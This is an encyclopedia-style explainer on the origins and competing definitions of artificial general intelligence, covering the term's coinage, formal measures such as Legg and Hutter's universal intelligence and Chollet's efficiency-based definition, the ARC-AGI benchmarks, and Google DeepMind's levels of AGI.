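# Artificial General Intelligence: A Contested Concept and Its Uses in Research and Business

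## Where does the term "artificial general intelligence" come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence (AI) system with broad rather than specialised ability. People disagree about how broad and how great that ability must be, and about whom to compare it with. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Several leading AI companies have made AGI their goal, as has the older and much smaller research community that brought the term into use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote this as one of many definitions and argue that the term has no precise meaning. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6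 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. A few days later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition.

### The ambition before the name

The phrase dates from the late 1990s, but researchers have had the goal since the field began. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a research meeting at Dartmouth College for the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) requested ten men and two months to study how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four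 suspected that the computers of the day were too slow and too small for much of this, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs. They called the subject "artificial intelligence", and the name quickly caught on, although according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, people adopted it without a formal definition.

Peter Voss, an engineer and entrepreneur who later helped name AGI, said on Intel's podcast InTechnology that the founders expected thinking machines within a year or two. The proposal itself is a little more careful, though still optimistic. It aims for "a significant advance" on one or more of its problems over the summer.

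According to Voss, researchers gradually turned from general intelligence to individual problems that seemed to require intelligence, and automated them one at a time. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers. Voss argues that the intelligence belonged to the engineers who had worked out how to make a computer play good chess, and that very little of it would carry over to anything else. Voss sells a rival approach to AI, which gives him a reason to tell the story this way. But Minsky, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, made a similar complaint in an interview published in 2000, saying that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and that hardly anybody was working on general intelligence.

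People working on thinking machines in the 1990s kept quiet about it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), that funding and interest in AI were low then, and anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Musser describes AGI as this community's banner during those years, which is slightly anachronistic because the community did not yet have the term. Goertzel privately called the subject "real AI".

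### A warning about weapons

*Nanotechnology and International Security* contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper in 1997 for a talk on the dangers of a new arms race. Most of it concerns assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Two rival states with assemblers could each double their arsenals very quickly. A state that started one doubling late would face an enemy twice as strong, so both would feel pressure to start first and perhaps to strike first.

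Gubrud reasoned that even if assemblers proved impossible, advanced AI alone could produce the same danger, because people limit the scale of industry and war. They get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to be "herded into senseless wars". If machines could replace human brains, a military economy could run itself and go into action without delay or resistance. He called such machines advanced artificial general intelligence, and defined them as systems that match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

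Gubrud's definition did not require machines to resemble the brain, be "conscious" or have any other ability that their job did not call for. His test was whether a machine could replace people at work, which is closer to OpenAI's charter than to the views of the researchers who popularized the term. But his purpose was very different from OpenAI's. He wanted arms control and, eventually, an international security system to replace armed confrontation between states.

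### A title for a book

The paper had no visible effect on AI research, and the phrase was later invented again. In the early 2000s, Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a collection of chapters by people trying to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew it would annoy people, since a program that finds patterns in genetic data is also real AI, and he wrote such programs himself. In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls emailing friends to ask for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other suggestions less.

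He described some of the others in a 2020 podcast, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. The group considered "broad AI" and "wide AI". Pei Wang, another former employee, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order, but the others objected to the acronym. "Artificial general intelligence" had a precedent in psychology, where "general intelligence", or the g factor, is what IQ tests are supposed to measure.

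Accounts differ on who first used the term "artificial general intelligence" and when. Goertzel credited Legg in 2011 and again in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, both times dating the term to around 2002. By 2020 he thought it was either Legg or Voss, in 2001 or 2002, and guessed that each believed he had invented it. Voss told InTechnology that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together in 2002, while the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Peter Voss*, gives the year as 2001.

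Documents from the time support the earlier year. A mailing-list thread archived in December 2001, *Re: Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, contains a notice from Voss inviting investors and future employees to hear about his company's "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)". Goertzel (2002) used the phrase and its abbreviation in *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* on 20 May 2002, as though readers would know them. The book's title also changed more gradually than the anecdote suggests. In November 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list in *Re: The nature of academia* that a chapter of his would appear in "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", so for a while the new name was only a subtitle. The group therefore probably had the term by the end of 2001. It is harder to say whether Legg or Voss supplied it, because Goertzel's earlier and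 firmer recollections point to Legg, but the oldest surviving use from the group is Voss's.

Goertzel and Voss both remember *Artificial General Intelligence* coming out in 2005, but its copyright page has 2007. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of work that had never had a name. They wanted to distinguish it from narrow AI, such as programs for chess, medical diagnosis or driving, which they said made up most research at the time, and from pure theory about the nature of intelligence, which included no plan for building anything. AGI research aimed at "engineering general intelligence in the short term". They loosely described an AGI as a system with a fair degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. The term therefore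 had two rather different meanings from the start, since Gubrud's definition contains nothing about self-understanding and mentions acquiring knowledge only as a means to getting a job done.

Gubrud's earlier use of the term came to light a few years later. Goertzel has given two accounts of how he learned of the 1997 paper. In 2011 he wrote that someone had drawn his attention to it, but in the 2020 recording he said that Gubrud had told him in person. The two men met at the second AGI conference. Goertzel's blog post dates the meeting to 2010, but it must have been 2009, because the annual series began in 2008 and he told Muehlhauser that they met at AGI-09. He also told Muehlhauser that Gubrud had used the term "in passing", which is a bit ungenerous, since Gubrud had defined it with some care. Still, there is no sign that anyone in Goertzel's circle had read the paper. Goertzel thinks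 the phrase looks obvious in hindsight, and he has joked that a Russian will turn up with an even earlier use, from 1953.

Goertzel promoted the term through meetings as well as a book title. He told Muehlhauser that one of his main aims was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He and Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and the first full conference, at the University of Memphis, in 2008. The workshop persuaded Goertzel that many AI researchers had hidden ambitions to build AGI because they feared for their reputations. By 2011 Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were calling AGI "the emerging term of art" for "real" AI, in a paper quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*.

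### Human-level AI, strong AI and superintelligence

Older terms were available, and Goertzel's group had reasons for turning each of them down.

"Human-level AI" was the most respectable alternative. McCarthy and other senior figures had written about it, and small academic workshops were using similar titles while the book was in preparation. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that there is no single human level. People are good at some kinds of task and poor at others, and it is unclear how to apply such an uneven standard to a machine whose design is not based on the brain. Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions tended to tie the goal to a favoured method, such as formal logic, and that he wanted conferences open to every method. Many people now use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, though the objection about the uneven standard is still raised.

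"Strong AI" causes more confusion because it has two meanings. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind and understand things, rather than merely simulate understanding. Searle's thesis is about minds, whereas most definitions of AGI are about abilities, so a person can consistently believe that a machine will one day do everything a scientist does and still understand nothing. Gubrud makes the same distinction in his aside about consciousness. Goertzel also objected that "strong AI" implies other AI is weak, when Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Even so, he and Pennachin slip into using the term in their own preface when they report how soon optimists expected success.

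Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is defined by how far it exceeds human intelligence. In the same year as Gubrud's paper, Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to ASI. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. AGI and ASI are different, but people have recently confused them in public discussion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean ASI, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

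### Generality and performance

Much of this confusion comes from treating intelligence as a ladder with narrow AI at the bottom, AGI in the middle and ASI at the top. Musser points out that generality and performance are separate dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks or environments a system can handle, and performance is how well it does any one of them, usually compared with people. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it is far better at arithmetic than any person and can do nothing else. The first large language models could attempt a request on almost any subject but often did it badly, so they were general and weak. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists other superhuman but narrow systems, including AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than any human scientist.

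A definition of AGI has to take a position on both generality and performance, and people who weight them differently can disagree about whether the same machine is AGI. Agüera y Arcas cares mostly about generality. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived with the language models of that time, even though those models were weak. They fall well short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, which also requires a certain level of performance. Generality also comes in degrees. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. At the 2010 AGI conference, he presented a formal measure that separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

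Most current arguments about AGI centre on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Agüera y Arcas argues that these models have such broad abilities because predicting the next word well, though it sounds like a narrow task, takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

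Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A set of chess problems measures only performance at chess. A benchmark for generality needs many different kinds of tasks.

An evaluator is a program or procedure that scores a proposed solution without human judgement. For a program that sorts lists, the evaluator might check that the output is in order and time the sorting. With a good evaluator, a computer can test huge numbers of candidate solutions unattended. One way to do this is evolutionary search, loosely modelled on natural selection, in which the computer repeatedly varies the candidates, scores them, and builds on selected ones. Evolutionary search has been part of AGI research from the beginning. Goertzel and Pennachin's book includes a chapter by Hugo de Garis on artificial brains assembled from evolved modules, with a section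 on a robot kitten called Robokitty.

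## What does AGI mean if intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt?

OpenAI's charter and Gubrud's 1997 paper define AGI by the work a machine can take over from people. Other researchers define it by how well a machine copes with tasks that nobody prepared it for. Their definitions don't list human skills, and some don't mention humans at all. This avoids the objection that people are an uneven standard, but someone still has to decide which tasks count, whether a machine deserves credit for what its makers built in, and whether the amount of data or computing power it uses matters.

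### A score over all possible environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the title of Goertzel's book, developed the broadest of these definitions with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed existing definitions into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it as a formula.

An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward, which shows how well things are going. Almost any test fits this scheme. In Legg and Hutter's simplest example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. The formula adds up how well the agent would do in every such environment:

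Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, or strictly its policy, the rule that picks each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer could simulate. Environments with an element of chance are included.
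- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that pay out 1 at most, so V never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.

The term 2^(−K) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

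Suppose that only three environments existed, with made-up and unrealistically small complexities. A generalist earns half the available reward in each, while a specialist plays perfect chess but earns nothing in the other two.

| Environment | K | Weight, 2^(−K) | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maze | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0 |
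| Chess | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.5 | 1 |

The generalist scores half the sum of the weights, or about 0.141, while the specialist scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that just keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded.

The formula has no threshold above which a system counts as an AGI. Humans are not a natural reference point on the scale either. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

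### Simple according to which machine?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure K on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing this machine is like choosing a programming language. On another machine, the program for chess could be very short and the one for the coin game long. If we swap the two complexities in the table, so that chess has a K of 2 and the coin game a K of 10, the generalist still scores 0.141 because it earns the same reward everywhere. The specialist now scores 0.25 and wins, although neither agent has changed.

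Any reference machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by a limited number of bits. Because K is an exponent in the formula, a change of eight bits changes a weight by a factor of 256, even though eight bits hardly matter for many other purposes, such as measuring a description that runs to millions of bits. Legg and Hutter conceded that switching machines could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

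Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. They examined AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If AIXI and the test share a reference machine, AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. Leike and Hutter then imagined an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to no reward ever again, while any other first move leads to full reward forever. They gave this environment nearly all the weight and divided the rest among all the others. The weighting is formally legitimate because every environment still has some weight, yet AIXI scores almost 0 and an agent that makes a different first move scores almost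 1. With a related construction, they proved that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some choice of weights.

These weightings are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural machine would be. They describe one serious attempt, from 2010, which failed. They also note that judging machines by how easily a standard machine can imitate them only moves the problem to the choice of standard. A flexible learner would probably still beat Deep Blue under most sensible choices of machine. But the score then depends on somebody's view of which worlds are simple and which hardly matter, much like deciding which skills to put on a list.

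The score is also impossible to calculate. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever without producing an answer, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness, arguing that mathematicians can define a random sequence precisely even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. They suggested estimating an agent's score by trying it in a sample of randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) later attempted an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

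Others object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The best-known rival definition of intelligence in AI also differs from Legg and Hutter's on simplicity, though simplicity is not the main disagreement.

### Skill that data can buy

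François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to judging intelligence by performance. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at any single task, either by writing their own knowledge into a program, which was also Voss's complaint about Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet imagines a program that only stores situations with the right response to each, and looks up the closest match when it meets a new one. Because a video game can generate endless practice, this program could eventually play it superbly and would still be useless at everything else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. Chollet thinks this is why chess looks like a sign of intelligence when it is not one in a machine.

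He therefore located intelligence in the learning. He defines it in plain English as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided that the skills are worth having and the tasks involve some novelty. Priors are whatever the system knows at the outset. Roughly, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

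The overall figure is the average across a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. Experience means the relevant new information the system takes in during practice. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the simplest strategy that worked during practice also works in the test.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game that is equally new to both. Each started with a tenth of the necessary information built in. One needed another two tenths from practice, and the other needed five tenths. The divisor is the total information from both sources, which is 0.3 for the quick learner and 0.6 for the slow one, so the quick learner is twice as intelligent on this game. Legg and Hutter would score each system on the reward it collected. That would also favor a quick learner, which spends less time playing badly, but it would favor a system with the whole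 strategy built in as well.

Chollet trusts simplicity less than Legg and Hutter do. In one of his examples, points on a line are labelled true or false. The point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. "True if greater than zero" is a very short rule that fits both, but it mislabels a third point at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, which Legg and Hutter never denied. They claim that favouring simple rules helps on average, and a single example is not enough to test that.

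The bigger disagreement is about scope. Chollet thinks it makes no sense to measure intelligence over all possible environments, partly because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. He compares the mind to the body. Human bodies can climb Everest and swim across lakes, though they evolved to do neither, but they could not survive on Venus. In his view, general intelligence is likewise general only within some range, and people can sensibly assess only the range that matters to them. So although Chollet does not specify which skills a machine must already have, his definition still uses humans as the guide to which skills it should be able to learn.

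Chollet's quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either, and they too need a fixed reference machine. He wanted a definition that would steer research, and does not claim to have found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, seems about right on this. One speaker doubts that the sprawling everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

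### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. Chollet allowed three attempts. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles involve no language and rely on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions and abilities that people seem to be born with: the assumptions that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and a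 basic sense of number and geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the later history of the tests, which the foundation, co-founded by Chollet, now runs. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Plain language models did badly for years. The breakthrough came with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the originals.

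The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models have since gained skill at both tests through training, whether or not developers intended it. In 2019 Chollet chose puzzles that he thought would be hard to generate artificially. A modern model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and, in its reasoning, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material, though the run does not show how much this contributed to its score.

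The foundation's response was ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small, turn-based video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to explore, learn how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and the games are meant to test that directly. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers made them unlike the public ones.

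Efficiency here means the number of actions. For each level that an AI completes, the scorer divides the human action count by the AI's and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that needs 100 actions where the human count is 10 gets 1%. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, even taking twice as many actions as the human leaves only 25% of the credit. (The formula printed by the foundation caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%. Its own explanation gives the maximum as 115%, and so does the account of the official scorer in *VISTA* (2026).)

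Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the fifth is worth five fifteenths. An AI might match the human count on levels 1 and 2, take twice as many actions on level 3 and get stuck on level 4. It would score (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, which is 25%. Another rule stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being extra fast on the others, so completing three levels out of five can never earn more than 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

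Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. When it states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The human count for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. People who got stuck do not affect the count, so an AI with a score of 100% would have done better than quite a few of the human players.

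A harness is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation tests models without a special harness for its official results because it wants to measure the model, not the harness builder's ingenuity. One harness, built by researchers who had seen some of the public games, raised a model's score from 0 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0 on another. Without a special harness, the best models scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026, though that figure is already out of date.

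ARC-AGI-3 captures only part of Chollet's definition. His formula divides by priors plus experience, but the games' scoring counts only experience, measured in actions. A language model's score is not reduced for having trained on a vast amount of text. The foundation relies on the novelty of the games to make that training irrelevant, though it says novelty eventually failed to do this for the grid puzzles. It is also an open question whether people or machines that learn grid games quickly also learn other things quickly. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should establish this statistically, by comparing success on the test with success at real tasks.

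Internal computation does not affect the score either, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* notes, so a machine could rehearse thousands of plans before each move. Chollet had said that a definition might include computing, time and energy, but he left them out of his formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The foundation reports the cost of each run separately from the score.

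### Adapting with too little

Pei Wang, who had wanted to call the field "general artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains this insufficiency as three conditions. An intelligent system is finite, with too little memory and time to process everything; it works in real time; and it is open, meaning that its makers do not fix the content of its tasks before they build it. Deep Blue fails the last condition, however well it plays, because its makers built it specifically for chess.

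Wang wanted a definition of intelligence that was simple, stayed close to ordinary usage, led to fruitful research and drew a sharp boundary. His boundary depends on how a system works, not how much it achieves. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains that adaptation in his sense is a matter of effort, so a system that makes the best use of what little it has can be intelligent and still fail.

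Legg and Hutter have some sympathy with this. They describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player soon learns that "yes" wins the money, but cannot know that saying "yes" in the thirteenth round will get him shot. An intelligent player dies, while a dim one who has missed the pattern may survive by luck. Legg and Hutter deal with such cases by averaging over many environments, so that sensible choices lead to better results overall, whereas Wang leaves success out of the definition altogether.

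Crosby and Shevlin (2020) think he went slightly too far. They suggest that task success should play a larger role, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. It would be odd to call a system intelligent if it adapted but never got better at anything. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) offers a compromise definition, which keeps the limits on energy, time and memory but also requires that what the system learns improve its predictions and its control over events.

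Legg and Hutter consider it either superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in the definition of intelligence. If every real system has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If somebody invented a computer without such limits, it would be strange to deny that it was intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against measuring intelligence relative to brain size, but it does not really apply to Wang's definition, which concerns only how a system behaves when its resources are insufficient.

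Wang also doubts that intelligence comes in amounts. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he points out that things can be comparable even when there is no unit for measuring them, and that some pairs may not be comparable at all. This affects what he means by "AGI", a term he uses in *A General Theory of Intelligence Chapter 2. Intelligent System* for what he thinks "AI" should have meant all along. An AGI in this sense is a machine that works in the right way, and it could be much less capable than a person.

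### The artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, starts from Wang's idea. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) criticises both Legg and Hutter and Chollet for treating intelligence as a property of software. What a program achieves also depends on the hardware that runs it and on its surroundings, which include whoever decides whether it has succeeded. Changing the hardware or the judge can therefore turn the same program's success into failure. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that mind and body interacted through the pineal gland. He suggests that the reference machine now plays the gland's role in AI theory. This helps explain Leike and Hutter's result, because if the interpreter between the program and the world can be chosen freely, one can always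 find an interpreter that makes a chosen program appear highly intelligent.

Bennett is less fair to Chollet when he says that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, equates simplicity with generality. Chollet argues nearly the opposite in his labelled points, and Bennett shares his suspicion of equating the two. Bennett recommends choosing the least restrictive rule that still does the job, rather than the simplest one. He reports that this improved generalisation by 110% to 500% in experiments with binary arithmetic, which is a large effect but in a very small domain.

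Bennett compares whole systems, hardware included, by the tasks they can complete, rather than giving each a score. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. This avoids having to weight the tasks, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. A chess computer and a translation program, for example, can't be ranked because each can do something the other cannot. Even an AI that outdid a biologist at everything except handling a pipette would not count as more adaptable than the biologist.

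Bennett defines AGI as a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". Such a system would decide what was worth investigating, then plan and run useful experiments. To do that, it would need its own motives, a grasp of cause and effect, and some sense of when to stop exploring and use what it has learned. Bennett also cares how many examples and how much energy a system needs to adapt, and he regards these as the main bottlenecks in current AI. Science is a sensible test of adaptation because nobody can supply the answers in advance. But scientists differ a lot in what they can do, and Bennett does not specify what kind of scientist he means.

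### Which machines would count?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several prominent definitions of AGI and concludes that they measure different quantities. These four do too, as can be seen by imagining a few machines.

One test case is a gigantic table that lists what AIXI would do in the first thousand steps of any environment. Leike and Hutter observe that a long enough table would come close to the top score on universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter would accept it as intelligent, since they don't consider an agent's internal workings. Chollet would not, because its makers had put in all the answers beforehand. Wang requires an agent to adapt to a shortage of knowledge, which the table would not have, and by Bennett's standards it would need an absurd amount of hardware to store.

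Another hypothetical machine learns any human skill from as few examples as a person needs, but it requires a year of supercomputer time to process each example and acts only when someone gives it a task. It satisfies Chollet's 2019 formula, which counts information but not computation. Wang would reject it because it doesn't work in real time, and Bennett because of its energy use and lack of initiative. If it could learn only human skills, it might also score poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure, which can give most of the weight to simple environments unrelated to human life.

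Wang would accept as AGI a small robot that had little memory and no fixed purpose but learned what it could from experience, even if it never became cleverer than a mouse. Legg and Hutter would give the robot a modest score for intelligence. It would fall far short of the human standard that Chollet and Bennett have in mind.

It is harder to find a machine that only Bennett would accept, because Wang requires much less. The nearest candidate is a machine that runs a laboratory by itself and learns quickly with few resources, but could never learn to tell a joke. The ARC Prize Foundation would reject it, since humans can learn to tell jokes. It fits Bennett's description of an artificial scientist well. But his stricter rule, that a system must be able to do everything its rival can, would exclude it if the rival scientist could tell jokes.

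## What does AGI mean if the human mind is the yardstick?

Chollet and Bennett use people to decide what an AGI should be able to learn. Many other definitions compare what the machine can already do with what people can do. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, defines AGI as AI that can equal or beat people at almost every mental task. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), an essay that quotes Hinton, points out that this leaves open which humans to use, which tasks to include and how many exceptions to allow. Since 2023, two groups of researchers have tried to settle these details.

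### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, wanted to replace a single finishing line with a scale, like the one engineers use for self-driving cars. They worked at Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg was one of them. After reviewing nine existing definitions, they decided to judge only what a machine can do, and to ignore how it does it and whether it is conscious. They also left out physical tasks, which in their view make a system more general but are not necessary for AGI. Their grid has rows for performance and columns for generality:

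| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None required | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
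| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and many later accounts still do. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of adults who have the relevant skill. An AI's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

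The general column requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it can be much better at a few of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Overall, the models therefore counted as Emerging AGI.

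Rival definitions also fit in the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who thought AGI had already arrived in 2023, were describing Level 1. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Level 4, and think Level 2 probably best fits many other definitions. Many arguments about whether AGI exists are therefore about which level should count as AGI.

However, Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rules. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the percentiles are supposed to refer to people who are skilled at drawing. It is far from obvious that DALL-E 2, which often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, was better than 90% of competent illustrators.

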